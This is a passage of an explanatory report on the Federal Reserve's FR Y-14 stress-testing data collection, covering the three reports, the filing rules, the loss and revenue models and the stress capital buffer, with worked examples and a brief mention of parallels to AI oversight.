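# Loan-level data collection and independent supervisory models: the Federal Reserve's FR Y-14 and its lessons for AI oversight

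## What the FR Y-14 is and why the Federal Reserve created it

The FR Y-14 is a set of three reports that the largest banks in the United States must file with the Federal Reserve, the country's central bank and the supervisor of its bank holding companies (the parent companies that own banks). The reports are formally titled Capital Assessments and Stress Testing, and one is annual, one quarterly and one monthly. They contain the banks' own forecasts of how they would fare in a recession and detailed records of their holdings, down to individual mortgages, credit card accounts, corporate loans and securities.

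The Fed uses those records to run the supervisory stress test, its own projection of each large bank's losses, revenue and capital in a hypothetical severe recession. It uses the result to set part of the bank's capital requirement, the amount of shareholders' money that the bank must keep available to absorb losses. The FR Y-14 data let the Fed make this projection itself, whereas a supervisor with only the bank's totals and projection could question that projection but would struggle to replace it. The collection is therefore a possible precedent for authorities that must assess AI systems built by private companies.

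### Why balance-sheet totals were not enough

Large bank holding companies file a standard quarterly report, the FR Y-9C, which contains their balance sheet and income statement. One line gives the total that the company has lent in first mortgages on houses. It is hard to tell from that total how much of the money the company would lose if house prices fell and unemployment rose.

Suppose two banks each report $50 billion of mortgages. The first bank's borrowers owe 60 percent of what their houses are worth. The second bank lent at the top of the boom, and its borrowers owe 95 percent. In the harsher of the two scenarios in the Federal Reserve's *The Supervisory Capital Assessment Program* (2009), the design paper for that year's bank stress test, house prices fall by 22 percent in 2009 and another 7 percent in 2010, about 27 percent in all. After that fall, the first bank's borrowers still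 own houses worth more than their debts. The second bank's borrowers owe about 30 percent more than their houses would sell for, so one who loses a job cannot repay the loan by selling the house. Until the defaults began, both banks would have reported the same mortgage total.

In the design paper, the Federal Reserve warned that banks' past mortgage losses might be an unreliable guide to future losses, given the recent path of house prices. While prices were rising, borrowers in trouble could usually sell or refinance, so even weak loans had produced few losses. According to Hirtle, Schuermann and Stiroh (2009), in *Macroprudential Supervision of Financial Institutions*, by late 2008 the existing capital standards also no longer gave a credible measure of whether a bank had enough capital for what was coming.

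Examiners could see more than the quarterly totals by inspecting a bank's internal risk systems, but each bank designed its own. Daniel Tarullo, then a Fed governor, told a Senate subcommittee in *Equipping financial regulators with the tools necessary to monitor systemic risk* (Tarullo, 2010) that supervision had concentrated on whether each firm's private system was valid, which made it hard to compare firms or add up their exposures. He called for standardized data that would arrive more often than the quarterly reports and with shorter delays. He did not want all data in real time, because he thought that would be expensive and add little to the supervision of individual firms.

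### The data requests of 2009

The Supervisory Capital Assessment Program, usually called the 2009 stress test, ran from late February to early May of that year. It covered the 19 US bank holding companies with more than $100 billion in assets, which together held two-thirds of the banking system's assets and more than half of its loans. Supervisors gave them the same two scenarios, one in line with professional forecasts and one "more adverse", and asked each company to project its losses and revenue over two years.

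The banks first projected their own losses for 12 categories of loans, most of which matched the categories in existing regulatory reports. Supervisors gave them a range of plausible loss rates for each category, and a bank could go below the range if it provided strong evidence. More than 150 supervisors, economists and analysts then reviewed the submissions.

To test the banks' figures, the reviewers needed facts that no regular report contained, and they asked for them. For home mortgages, each bank supplied a breakdown of its portfolio by:

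- the borrower's credit score;
- the loan-to-value ratio, which is the debt as a share of the property's value;
- the year of origination;
- location, type of product and how fully the borrower had documented income.

Most of these characteristics predicted default strongly, and supervisors used them to adjust the banks' loss estimates. For commercial property, they asked for the type of building, its location, the loan's maturity and the ratio of the property's income to its debt payments. They then built a model for loans due in 2009 and 2010, and used it to assess whether each borrower could refinance by comparing the loan's current loan-to-value ratio with a benchmark. For securities, they examined more than 100,000 holdings.

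The extra detail did not always change the results. On credit cards, the Federal Reserve found that its results were generally close to the banks' own once it had applied common assumptions to all of them, but the detail still let supervisors confirm the figures. Hirtle and colleagues, who worked at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, also thought that an independent estimate put supervisors in a stronger position in discussions with the banks.

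Still, the 2009 test depended on the banks more than later tests did. In *Stress Testing Banks*, a speech he gave as Fed chairman, Bernanke (2013) recalled that supervisors had started from the firms' own estimates and that there had not been time to produce completely independent ones. Tarullo (2010), in *Lessons from the Crisis Stress Tests*, reported that many banks could not quickly and consistently add up their exposures across products, business lines and legal entities. A supervisor who asks for loan data in the middle of a crisis may therefore find that the bank cannot readily produce it. This is a practical reason for a standing report, separate from the argument about independence, because a bank that files every month has to maintain the systems needed to file.

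### From a one-off request to a standing report

In 2010 Congress passed the Dodd-Frank Act, the main US financial reform law after the crisis. The act requires the Fed to stress test large bank holding companies every year. In early 2011 the Fed ran a second exercise on the same 19 firms, reviewing their plans for dividends and share buybacks. In June it proposed a rule to require such capital plans every year, but it had not yet worked out which data the banks would have to send with them.

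In September 2011, the Federal Reserve's *Capital Plans; Proposed Agency Information Collection Activities* proposed an annual FR Y-14A and a quarterly FR Y-14Q for 19 filers, the firms from the 2009 stress test. The Fed explained that in the years before the crisis, many banks had paid out large amounts of capital without properly considering how a long downturn would affect them.

The first design was less detailed than today's. Banks would report corporate loans individually, and would do the same for commercial property loans of $1 million or more. They would report mortgages, credit cards and other consumer lending only by segment, meaning groups of loans with similar risk characteristics. The Fed asked for comment on how much extra work it would take to report some consumer portfolios at the loan level, with one record per loan or account, and it made that change within a year. The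 annual and quarterly reports began in the fall of 2011, and the monthly FR Y-14M, with individual mortgages and card accounts, followed in June 2012.

By the spring of 2013, according to Bernanke, the Fed held records on more than 350 million consumer loans and more than 200,000 commercial loans. These records covered over two-thirds of the $4.2 trillion in loans and leases at the 18 firms in that year's test. The Fed was running more than 40 models on the data, and Bernanke said it was close to being able to estimate each firm's results fully independently. In the methods appendix to its 2013 results, the Fed wrote that it had refined most of its models over the previous year, in some cases using more detailed FR Y-14 data.

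### What the three reports contain

The annual report contains the bank's own projections, while the quarterly and monthly reports contain the data the supervisor needs to make independent ones. The filer counts and dates in the table come from the *Supporting Statement for the Capital Assessments and Stress Testing Reports*, in which the Federal Reserve justifies the collection under US paperwork law.

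| Report | Main contents | Data as of | Due | Filers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FR Y-14A (annual) | The bank's own projections of losses, revenue, balance sheet and capital | December 31 | April 5 | 35 |
| FR Y-14Q (quarterly) | Corporate and commercial property loans, securities, trading positions, counterparties, revenue | End of the quarter | 47 days after the quarter ends (52 for the December quarter) | 35 |
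| FR Y-14M (monthly) | Individual first mortgages, home equity loans and credit card accounts, plus address matching | Last business day of the month | 30th day of the next month | 33 |

The **FR Y-14A**, the annual report, is divided into sections called schedules. In the main one, the Summary schedule, the bank projects its income statement, balance sheet and capital for each quarter under each scenario. Other schedules cover the economic assumptions behind the bank's own scenarios, the terms of its capital instruments, losses from operational failures such as fraud or lawsuits, and planned changes to the business. The bank must also explain its methods in writing, including the models it used. The Fed can therefore compare a bank's forecast with its own and look for the reasons when they differ.

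The quarterly report, the FR Y-14Q, has 12 schedules. The wholesale lending schedule has a record for each corporate or commercial property loan, including the amount, the maturity and the bank's internal risk rating. The securities schedule lists each holding. Another schedule breaks revenue down by line of business, because trading fees and mortgage interest respond differently to a recession. The counterparty schedule identifies the firms that would owe the bank the most on derivatives and similar contracts. The report also covers some consumer lending, including car loans, small business loans and foreign credit cards.

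The monthly report, the FR Y-14M, covers first mortgages, home equity lending and domestic credit cards. A fourth schedule, Address Matching, lets the Fed connect a first mortgage with a home equity loan on the same house. The Fed needs both because the home equity lender usually gets paid only after the first lender has recovered everything. A home equity loan worth 20 percent of a house is therefore riskier if a first mortgage already takes up 75 percent.

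The data the Fed collects are harder to separate from the banks' own predictions when they cover trading. On the trading schedule, banks use their own pricing models to estimate how much their positions would gain or lose if interest rates, share prices and other market prices moved by given amounts. For the fourth quarter, they also file a stressed version of the counterparty schedule, with exposures recalculated under the global market shock, a set of sudden, hypothetical price moves that the Fed applies to banks with large trading books. Internal ratings on corporate loans also reflect the banks' judgment. The Fed's independence is therefore greatest for household loans, where the records are mostly facts such as a balance, a credit score or a missed payment.

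The Fed revises the schedules as bank lending changes, most recently for loans to nondepository financial institutions (NDFIs), which are lenders and funds that take no deposits, such as private credit funds. The Fed recently added new NDFI categories to the FR Y-9C, but in a May 2026 notice, *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026), it judged those five categories too coarse for stress testing. Starting with data for December 31, 2026, banks must classify NDFI borrowers more finely on the corporate loan schedule and supply financial data about most of them. They must also report when a corporate borrower has broken a financial covenant, a promise in the loan contract such as a cap on debt, because such breaches tend to come well before a missed payment. Supervisors face the same problem as in 2009, now in a new market. They know how much banks have lent to these funds in total,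 but want to know which funds borrowed and on what terms.

### Who must file, and when

The reports apply to US bank holding companies, the US holding companies of foreign banks, and savings and loan holding companies that do not mainly sell insurance or run commercial businesses. The foreign banks' holding companies first reported data for the end of 2016, and the savings and loan holding companies began filing in 2020. The threshold for all three is $100 billion in total assets, averaged over the four most recent quarters. A company that crosses it must start reporting from the first day of the next quarter.

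Section 165 of the Dodd-Frank Act requires the Fed to stress test large bank holding companies and to make them run their own tests and report the results. Section 5 of the Bank Holding Company Act of 1956 lets the Fed require reports on a holding company's finances and risk controls, and related statutes extend the reporting duty to savings and loan companies and foreign banks' US companies.

A 2018 law relaxed the testing requirement, which originally applied to companies with at least $50 billion in assets. Companies with $250 billion or more still face a supervisory test every year, while those between $100 billion and $250 billion face one only periodically. But a company with $120 billion files the FR Y-14 on the same monthly and quarterly schedule as one twenty times its size.

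A bank has to complete many of the quarterly and monthly schedules only if the relevant portfolio exceeds a materiality threshold. The Federal Reserve gives the example of a firm in Category I, the group with the strictest rules, made up of the US banks that regulators consider most important to the global financial system. Such a firm must file a schedule if the portfolio exceeds either $5 billion or 5 percent of the firm's Tier 1 capital (mainly common shares and retained profits). Banks had asked whether both parts of this test use a four-quarter average, and the Federal Reserve confirmed in the May 2026 notice that they do. If the firm exceeds either threshold as of June 30, it has to file for the September reporting date. The Fed does not tell existing filers when they have crossed a threshold, so they have to track this themselves.

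A firm's Tier 1 capital determines which of the two thresholds it reaches first. The thresholds are equal for a firm with $100 billion of Tier 1 capital. A firm with $40 billion reaches the percentage threshold first, at a portfolio of $2 billion, while a firm with $200 billion reaches the $5 billion threshold first. Portfolios too small to reach either threshold remain in the stress test. The Federal Reserve said in its 2011 proposal that it would assign them losses consistent with the scenario.

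The trading and counterparty schedules have separate reporting dates because trading positions can change within a day. For the fourth quarter, banks report them as of the date the Fed chose for the global market shock. Under the 2011 design, the Fed announced this date only after it had passed, so that banks could not reduce their positions in advance. The filing is due 52 days after the Fed gives notice of the date or on March 15, whichever comes first. The stressed counterparty figures are due on April 5.

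### The stress test result and the stress capital buffer

In the supervisory stress test, the Fed starts from each bank's actual position and projects it through nine quarters of the hypothetical recession. The most important measure is the common equity ratio, which is the bank's common equity (the capital that takes losses first) divided by its risk-weighted assets (a total in which riskier assets count for more). The ratio falls as projected losses accumulate, and at some point it reaches a low.

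The Fed turns that fall into a requirement called the stress capital buffer. The calculation is:

*stress capital buffer = (starting ratio − lowest projected ratio) + four quarters of planned common dividends as a share of risk-weighted assets*

If the sum is less than 2.5 percent, the buffer is 2.5 percent. It is added to the 4.5 percent minimum that applies to every bank, and the largest banks have a further surcharge, as Hello Banker's *US Federal Reserve Board announces final individual capital requirements for large banks* (2025) sets out. A bank that falls below the combined figure faces limits on its dividends, share buybacks and bonuses.

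Suppose a bank has $500 billion of risk-weighted assets and a common equity ratio of 12 percent. In the Fed's projection, the ratio falls 2.7 points to 9.3 percent. The bank plans to pay $2.5 billion in dividends over four quarters, which equals 0.5 percent of its risk-weighted assets. Together, these make its buffer 3.2 percent. Adding the 4.5 percent minimum, the bank needs a ratio of 7.7 percent before any surcharge.

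This is why errors and omissions in the FR Y-14 can cost a bank money. If the same bank misreports its mortgages so that they look riskier than they are, and the Fed's models project an extra $1 billion of losses after tax, the low point falls by 0.2 points and the buffer rises to 3.4 percent. The bank must then hold another $1 billion of capital. A mistake in the other direction leaves it with too little capital for its risks. But if a bank's calculated figure is well under 2.5 percent, a small error doesn't change its buffer, because the 2.5 percent floor still applies.

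The Federal Reserve has temporarily stopped using new data to set new capital requirements. In February it voted to keep the existing buffers until 2027 so that it could first revise its models in light of public comments (Federal Reserve, 2026). It still ran the June 2026 test, using models it described as largely unchanged (Federal Reserve, 2026). Campbell (2026) reported in *Banks ace stress test, but no capital changes at stake* that the banks' combined capital fell by less than in any test since the Fed reformed the regime in 2020, but the result did not change any bank's buffer.

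On September 30, 2026, the Fed's board voted 6–1 to invite comment on its scenarios and models every year and to average each bank's results over two years (Campbell, 2026, *Fed finalizes stress test reforms, takes comment on scenarios*). The averaging begins in 2028, and the Fed expects the package to halve the yearly swings in capital requirements, according to an article by 鲍 on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn (*美联储6比1投票通过压力测试改革*). The new rules also change the test calendar, so some filing dates may move. With averaging, a data error that adds 0.2 points to one year's result will add 0.1 points to the buffer in each of two consecutive years.

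## How loan and trading records become a loss estimate

The Fed converts FR Y-14 records into projected losses with more than a dozen loan models, plus others for securities, trading positions and revenue. For most types of loan it uses a single formula, which appears in the Federal Reserve's *Descriptions of Supervisory Models* and applies to each quarter of the hypothetical recession:

*expected loss = probability of default × loss given default × exposure at default*

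The probability of default is how likely the borrower is to stop paying during the quarter. Loss given default is the share of the debt that the bank then fails to recover, and exposure at default is how much the borrower owes when they default. If a borrower owes $200,000, has a 3 percent chance of defaulting and would cost the bank 25 percent of the debt, multiplying the three gives an expected loss of $1,500. The bank will actually lose either nothing or about $50,000 on that loan. Across 10,000 similar loans, the expected loss is $15 million, and the actual loss should be close to that if both percentages are right for the recession being modeled.

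### From the bank's file to the Fed's total

Suppose a household with a $400,000 house owes $280,000 on a first mortgage and $60,000 on a home equity loan. Under the Federal Reserve's *Instructions for Preparation of Capital Assessments and Stress Testing Report*, the bank files a separate record of each loan in the FR Y-14M, along with the address-matching data that connect them. Automated edit checks flag values that are missing, impossible or inconsistent with another report. If a value is still missing when the Fed runs its models, the Fed substitutes an assumption.

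The link matters once house prices fall. In *Proposals to enhance the transparency and public accountability*, a 2025 staff memo to the Fed's board, Aiken, Williams and colleagues described a proposed scenario for 2026 in which house prices fall 29 percent. The household's home would then be worth $284,000, and if selling it cost 10 percent of the price, $255,600 would remain. All of that would go to the first mortgage, which would still be $24,400 short, so the bank would recover nothing on the home equity loan. If the house had no first mortgage, the bank would recover the whole $60,000, even though the home equity record could be the same in both cases.

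The Fed estimates how likely such loans are to default by fitting equations to the past performance of loans from many lenders. It generally applies the same equations to every bank, so two loans with the same reported characteristics get the same projected loss whichever bank holds them.

Some of this history comes from outside the FR Y-14. The Fed uses loan-level data from many banks and mortgage originators for defaults on first mortgages, and commercial data on mortgages that lenders packaged into securities for the losses after default. Its model for commercial property loans combines FR Y-14Q records with data on the performance of similar loans in commercial mortgage-backed securities.

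For credit cards, the Fed relies on FR Y-14M records that start in June 2013. The only US recession since then came in 2020, when unemployment jumped but card defaults did not follow in the usual way, partly because of government support. The Federal Reserve's *Proposed Model Changes for 2026 Stress Test* (2025) proposes using card data up to June 2023 and adding a term for the pandemic period. The Fed explained that without this term, the model would lose much of its sensitivity to unemployment. The Fed has hundreds of millions of loan records, but very few severe recessions from which to learn how loans behave in one.

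The Fed then applies the equations to each loan's characteristics and the economic conditions in the scenario. In the scenario proposed for 2026, unemployment reaches 10 percent, commercial property prices fall 40 percent and share prices fall by more than half. The Fed described the final version as substantially similar, according to the ABA Banking Journal's *Fed finalizes annual stress test scenarios for large banks* (2026).

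The Fed then adds up the losses by portfolio and by quarter. Loan losses reduce a bank's income through provisions, the amounts it adds to its reserve for bad debts. The Fed sizes that reserve to cover the losses it projects over the next four quarters. It subtracts provisions and any losses on securities and trading from projected revenue, and uses the result to calculate the capital ratio used to set the stress capital buffer. In the June 2026 test, the 32 banks' hypothetical losses came to $708 billion (Daly, 2026, *US Banks Ace Fed's 2026 Stress Test*).

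For some consumer loans and for business credit cards, the Fed projects net charge-offs directly instead of using the default formula, according to its *Overview of Modeling Framework*. Net charge-offs are the debts that banks write off, minus whatever they later collect. This method needs less data, but banks have some discretion over when to write off a debt, and write-offs often come later than defaults, particularly in a downturn. In its 2025 proposals, the Fed suggested multiplying the reserves on some of these portfolios by 1.15 to allow for the delay.

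### First mortgages

The Federal Reserve lists five key fields from the FR Y-14M for its first mortgage model:

- the borrower's credit score;
- the loan-to-value ratio when the lender made the loan;
- whether the interest rate is fixed or adjustable;
- payment status, meaning how many days late the borrower is;
- the unpaid balance.

Location matters too, because the Fed has used state and county house-price and unemployment figures. The Federal Reserve's *Portfolios of Hypothetical First-Lien Mortgages Data Definitions*, which covers sample portfolios, includes the property's state and occupancy status.

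The Fed calculates the chance of default in stages, sorting loans into four groups: current, impaired, in default and paid off. A loan is impaired when the borrower is 90 to 179 days late, and in default at 180 days. Five equations give the probability that a loan will move from one group to another during a quarter. Suppose 2 percent of current loans become impaired in one quarter, and 40 percent of impaired loans default in the next. Out of 1,000 current loans, 20 become impaired and 8 of those then default. The other 12 stay impaired, become current again or are paid off.

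The equations include early repayment because a borrower who has paid off a loan can no longer default on it. When mortgage rates fall, more borrowers may refinance, while the bank keeps the loans of those who can't. The model therefore uses the scenario's interest rates as well as its house prices.

For loans that default, the Fed's 2025 models first projected how long the bank would take to sell the house, then how much the bank would lose, given that delay and the features of the loan. In October 2025 the Fed proposed to replace the projected delay with one fixed delay for every loan. The existing equation was complicated, responded little to its inputs and projected longer delays than those on recent sales. The Fed would set the fixed delay at the 75th percentile for loans that banks liquidated between 2005 and 2019, so three-quarters of those sales were at least as quick.

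Averages hide much of the information in these fields. Suppose two banks each hold $10 billion of mortgages with an average current loan-to-value ratio of 70 percent. All of Bank A's loans are at 70 percent, while half of Bank B's balance is at 50 percent and half at 90 percent. If house prices fall 29 percent and a sale costs 10 percent of the price, a house that was worth $100 brings in $63.90. A lender owed $70 loses $6.10, or 8.7 percent of the debt. A lender owed $50 loses nothing, and one owed $90 loses $26.10, or 29 percent. The default rates below are assumptions.

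| Loans | Balance | Loan-to-value ratio | Default rate | Loss given default | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank A, all loans | $10 billion | 70% | 4% | 8.7% | $35 million |
| Bank B, first half | $5 billion | 50% | 2% | 0% | $0 |
| Bank B, second half | $5 billion | 90% | 12% | 29% | $174 million |

Bank B loses five times as much as Bank A, but a supervisor who knew only the average loan-to-value ratio would expect both to lose $35 million. Knowing Bank B's average default rate of 7 percent and average loss given default of 14.5 percent would improve the estimate. Multiplying those by $10 billion gives about $102 million, still far below $174 million, because the loans most likely to default also lose the most when they do.

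In this example, a table of balances by loan-to-value band would have been enough to find the problem, and supervisors asked for breakdowns of that kind in 2009. But tables become unwieldy when several characteristics matter together. Ten credit score bands, ten loan-to-value bands, two interest rate types, three payment groups and 50 states make 30,000 combinations.

The example also assumes that house prices fall equally everywhere. In 2025 the Fed instead projected separate paths for states and counties, using the past relationship between local and national prices. For example, the loss given default on a 70 percent loan would rise to 16 percent in a state where prices fell 35 percent, and drop to 1 percent in a state where they fell 23 percent.

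The Federal Reserve proposed to apply the same percentage fall in prices in every region, because the states that suffer most differ from one recession to another. It would still use local history to estimate some of the equations. A uniform fall treats banks in different regions alike, but a bank with most of its loans in one overheated market would face no larger fall than a bank with loans across the country.

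In practice the Fed estimates losses on defaulted home loans statistically, so the example simplifies its method. The arithmetic is closer to the commercial property model, where loss given default is:

*1 − (property value ÷ committed loan balance), or zero if the property is worth more than the loan*

For commercial property, the Fed starts from the valuation in the bank's file, adjusts it for the fall in market prices, and then applies a distressed-sale discount that it estimates from actual transactions. The Fed also estimates the default rate itself, but an inflated starting valuation would still reduce the projected loss. The model for first mortgages has the same weakness to a lesser degree, because it uses the loan-to-value ratio that the lender recorded when it made the loan.

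### Corporate loans

Banks report corporate loans on Schedule H.1 of the quarterly report. The key fields differ for each part of the loss formula:

| Part of the formula | Key fields from Schedule H.1 |
|---|---|
| Probability of default | Borrower's country, borrower's industry, the bank's internal risk rating |
| Loss given default | Country, type of credit, rank of the bank's claim, business line that made the loan |
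| Exposure at default | Type of credit, amount the borrower may draw, amount already drawn |

The effect of the bank's internal risk rating depends on whether the borrower's shares trade publicly. For a listed company, the Federal Reserve starts with a company-specific default probability from a model that links the value of a business to its credit risk. For an unlisted company, it starts with the average default probability for businesses with the same industry, country and rating category. It then adjusts this starting figure as the economy in the scenario changes.

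Exposure needs its own calculation because many companies have credit lines that they have not fully used, and a company in trouble often draws more before it defaults. The formula for a credit line is:

*exposure at default = amount drawn + drawdown rate × amount not yet drawn*

The Fed set the drawdown rate from records of defaulted borrowers in the Shared National Credit database, which covers large loans that several banks share. Suppose a company has drawn $40 million of a $100 million credit line, and the drawdown rate is 50 percent. Its exposure at default is $70 million. With a loss given default of 40 percent and a default probability of 5 percent, the expected loss is $1.4 million. If the bank gives the company a better rating, with a default probability of 2 percent, the expected loss falls to $560,000.

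The Fed's independence is therefore only partial for unlisted companies. Banks grade borrowers on different scales, so one bank's grade 4 may be another's grade 6. The Fed converts the grades to a common scale, using information that the banks also supply. The conversion does not correct for a bank that grades all its borrowers too generously. If every bank misjudged the same industry, the converted ratings would share that mistake.

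The Fed's loss estimate for loans already in trouble depends on the bank's judgment in another way. The Fed sets the default probability of these loans at 100 percent and bases the initial loss on the reserve the bank has set aside. A bank that has been slow to recognize a loss may therefore get a lower loss estimate.

In October 2025 the Fed proposed new models for corporate default and corporate loss. They would replace narrow groupings of default probabilities, which come from an outside vendor, with broad groups of external credit ratings. This would simplify the Fed's work, but the Fed would still depend on the banks because the bank's internal rating would still determine the group.

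Both models would also use the BBB spread as the main economic variable. This is the extra interest investors demand on corporate bonds near the bottom of the investment-grade range over US government bonds. It reaches 5.7 percentage points in the proposed 2026 scenario. The Federal Reserve preferred it to unemployment and economic output because those variables gave unstable and sometimes implausible results once the data included the pandemic.

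Some other changes would make particular fields matter less. Under the 2025 models, the borrower's country could raise or lower the share of a loan that the bank loses. The Fed proposed to remove that adjustment. It also proposed a 50 percent drawdown rate for standby letters of credit, which are promises by the bank to pay if its customer doesn't. The earlier models assumed the bank would have to pay the full amount.

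### Trading positions

The Fed depends heavily on the banks when it estimates trading losses. A large bank may hold contracts whose values depend on many market prices, and the Fed would need a working copy of each bank's pricing systems to revalue them itself. Instead, the bank reports how its positions respond to price changes, and the Fed decides what price changes to assume. In its Stress Testing Policy Statement, reproduced by CustomsMobile, the Fed gives trading and counterparty losses as its example of relying on output from the banks' internal models.

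The Federal Reserve's *Market Risk Models* (2025) describes a trading loss calculation with two components, one using market values and the other using sensitivities. Market values suit positions to which the Fed can apply a percentage fall. For example, a 30 percent fall in a $200 million holding is a $60 million loss. A sensitivity is the gain or loss from a small move in one price or interest rate.

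Suppose a bank reports that its share positions lose $4 million for every 1 percent fall in share prices. If the Fed's shock is a 40 percent fall, multiplying gives a loss of $160 million. But the bank also owns options that pay out when prices fall a long way, so its losses grow more slowly as the market drops. The bank therefore revalues the positions at several price levels and reports losses of $35 million after a 10 percent fall, $60 million after 20 percent and $70 million after 40 percent. The best estimate is then $70 million, less than half the $160 million found by multiplying.

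The Fed chose the 40 percent, but the $70 million came from the bank's pricing model. If that model overstates the options' payout by $20 million, the Fed's loss estimate is $20 million too low. Applying the same shocks to every bank makes the results easier to compare, but it does not reveal this kind of error.

The Fed's global market shock has covered more than 20,000 risk factors, which are market prices, rates and similar quantities that can affect the value of a position. In October 2025 the Fed proposed to cut the number it models and publishes to about 2,300. According to Aiken and colleagues, it would choose them based on their relevance to the scenario's narrative, their importance, data quality and consistency across asset types.

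A shorter list is easier to explain and check, but it may miss some risks. For example, a bank might have bought ten-year bonds and sold nine-year bonds, expecting the gap between their prices to change. The bank shows almost no loss if the Fed moves both prices by the same amount, but the loss could be large if the Fed moves them separately.

The cut did not immediately reduce the data banks had to handle. The staff memo recommended that the Fed keep supplying all the shock values for 2026 so banks would not have to rebuild their systems right away. The Federal Reserve's *Dodd-Frank Act Stress Tests 2026* page has final versions of both the simplified and the full set, with a map between them.

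The staff also proposed to shorten the time the Fed assumes a bank needs to sell or hedge its positions. The assumed times ranged from 3 to 12 months, and would become 1 month for assets that trade easily and 3 months for the rest. Prices usually move less over shorter periods. The staff estimated that the changes to the global market shock would lower stress capital buffers by about 0.1 percentage points on average.

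All losses from the global market shock fall in the first quarter of the projection, while loan losses build up over nine quarters. The Federal Reserve lets a bank use positions from its regular weekly risk report if the report falls in the same business week as the official date.

Securities that a bank holds as investments get more independent treatment. The Fed takes each holding from Schedule B.1 and projects its value under the scenario:

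- For US Treasury bonds, it calculates the present value of the future payments.
- For mortgage securities with government-backed guarantees, it uses an outside vendor's pricing model.
- For most other debt securities, it uses duration, a measure of how much the price changes when interest rates move. A bond with a duration of 5 loses about 10 percent of its value if its yield rises by 2 percentage points.

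The Fed also uses banks' own ratings when it tests what would happen if a bank's largest trading counterparty failed. The test leaves out some governments that the Fed considers very unlikely to default. Until 2025 it excluded the G7 countries. Since 2026 it has excluded the United States and any government that banks rate at the equivalent of AA- or above, using the median rating if the banks disagree. One optimistic bank has little influence on the median when several banks have rated the same government, whereas a lender's own rating of an unlisted company goes directly into that lender's result.

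### Revenue

A bank's revenue offsets some of its losses, so an error in projecting revenue affects capital as much as an error in a loan model does. The Federal Reserve divides revenue and expenses into 23 components, such as interest on loans, investment banking fees and staff pay, and projects 18 of them with statistical equations. The equations depend partly on each bank's recent performance, so unlike the loan models, they contain adjustments for individual banks.

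In October 2025 the Fed proposed to replace the whole set of models. For interest income, the new models would use more of the detailed data, projecting interest on loans from the individual records in the FR Y-14M and FR Y-14Q, particularly whether each loan's rate is fixed or variable. Suppose two borrowers each owe $1 million at 7 percent, and short-term interest rates fall by 3.5 percentage points. The borrower with a variable rate pays the bank $35,000 a year instead of $70,000, while the one with a fixed rate still pays $70,000. The Fed could not work out the bank's lost interest from its total lending alone.

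For noninterest income, which is mostly fees, the Fed instead proposed to start with the bank's own projections and use them to calculate how the income falls in the recession. It would then project some expenses from their relationship to income. The Fed argued that banks understand their own businesses and that it had struggled to model these activities from historical data.

Under this approach, a bank's income projections in the FR Y-14A would help determine the Fed's result instead of only serving as a comparison. The bank would then have a reason to make optimistic projections, since higher projected fees would tend to reduce its capital requirement. The Fed would depend on the bank more directly than it does with corporate ratings, because the bank would be forecasting the same item the Fed wants to estimate.

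### Which of the October 2025 changes took effect

In their memo, Aiken and colleagues estimated how the proposed models would have changed the results of the 2024 and 2025 tests. The banks' capital ratio fell by an average of 2.1 percentage points across the two tests under the existing models, and would have fallen by 1.8 points under the proposed ones.

| Group of models | Average change in the fall (percentage points) |
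|---|---|
| Loans | −0.4 |
| Securities | +0.1 |
| Trading and other market risk | −0.2 |
| Operational losses, such as fraud and lawsuits | −0.5 |
| Revenue | +0.7 |

The total change is small because larger changes partly cancel out. The new revenue models alone would have increased the fall by a third. For a bank with $500 billion of risk-weighted assets, 0.7 percentage points is $3.5 billion of capital, with no change in the bank's loans. Detailed records give the Fed better inputs, but the result still depends heavily on which equations it chooses.

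The proposals would also have changed the reports. The Fed planned to drop about 20 home equity fields it did not need. It would collect more data on hedges (positions banks take to offset their risks) and on agreements under which card issuers share revenue and losses with their partners.

The main model changes did not apply to the June 2026 test. The Federal Reserve's *2026 Supervisory Stress Test Methodology* (2026) describes three notable updates to the 2025 models, including the new treatment of governments in the counterparty test and a broader adjustment for card-sharing agreements. The Fed also finished phasing in a change to its projections of staff pay.

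The third update concerned loans that banks carry at market value. The Fed cut its assumed loss on a defaulted loan from 75 to 50 percent of the balance. FR Y-14Q data on how borrowers had used their credit lines also led it to cut the assumed drawdown rate on unused corporate lines from 100 to 65 percent. The changes to the treatment of these loans and to the counterparty test matched the Fed's earlier decision to recalculate Morgan Stanley's stress capital buffer after the bank asked it to reconsider.

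鲍 reported that the final rules of September 30 were largely the same as the 2025 proposals and updated the global market shock. Banks with large trading books will face two sets of market shocks each year, and the Fed will use whichever produces the larger loss. The article does not give a final number of risk factors or say whether the Fed adopted the new corporate models unchanged. On the same day, the Fed opened a new 60-day comment period on how to model noninterest income, so it has not yet decided how much to rely on the banks' own projections of that income.

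## The supervisors' case for holding the raw data

The Fed collects the FR Y-14 to rely as little as possible on banks' own estimates. It still uses those estimates in some cases, such as trading losses. Under its *Stress Testing Policy Statement*, Fed staff check them through examinations, extra data or comparisons with other estimates.

Supervisors want the raw data partly because a bank that projects smaller losses may need less capital, which gives it an incentive to underestimate its own risk. If each bank uses its own model, outsiders cannot tell whether two banks' results differ because of their loans or their models. Supervisors also expect signs of trouble to appear in individual loan records before they appear in a bank's totals.

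### One model for every bank

Suppose two banks hold identical $10 billion credit card portfolios. One projects a 15 percent loss in a recession, and the other projects 20 percent. The second bank looks riskier only because its model is more cautious. If supervisors set capital requirements from these figures, the second bank would have to hold more capital. The Fed avoids this by applying the same equations to both banks.

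For the same reason, the Fed turns down some information that might be useful. A bank may have evidence that its customers repay more reliably than the Fed's model predicts. In 2009, supervisors accepted such evidence if it was strong. The Fed now uses extra data only if it can collect comparable data from every bank with a material exposure in that area. Otherwise, it would mostly receive data from banks whose projected losses it would lower.

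Suppose ten banks each have $10 billion of card loans. In a recession, five of them would lose 15 percent and the other five 21 percent. The Fed's model projects 18 percent for all ten, which gives the correct total of $18 billion. The five safer banks then send the Fed evidence that their loans are safer, and the Fed lowers their rate to 15 percent. The riskier banks send nothing and stay at 18 percent. The projected total falls to $16.5 billion, which is $1.5 billion too low, even though the evidence the Fed accepted was accurate.

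The policy makes the five safer banks hold capital against losses they would not suffer. To correct this fairly, the Fed has to work out which loan characteristic explains the difference and then collect it from every bank. A supervisor that insists on a common model therefore has a reason to keep adding fields.

### Do banks understate their own risk?

Basel II, an international capital standard, gave researchers a way to test this. It took effect in Germany in 2007 and let a bank calculate the capital it needed for a loan from its own estimate of the borrower's probability of default, with a higher estimate requiring more capital. *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation* (Behn, Haselmann and Vig, 2021) examined those estimates using the German central bank's register of large loans.

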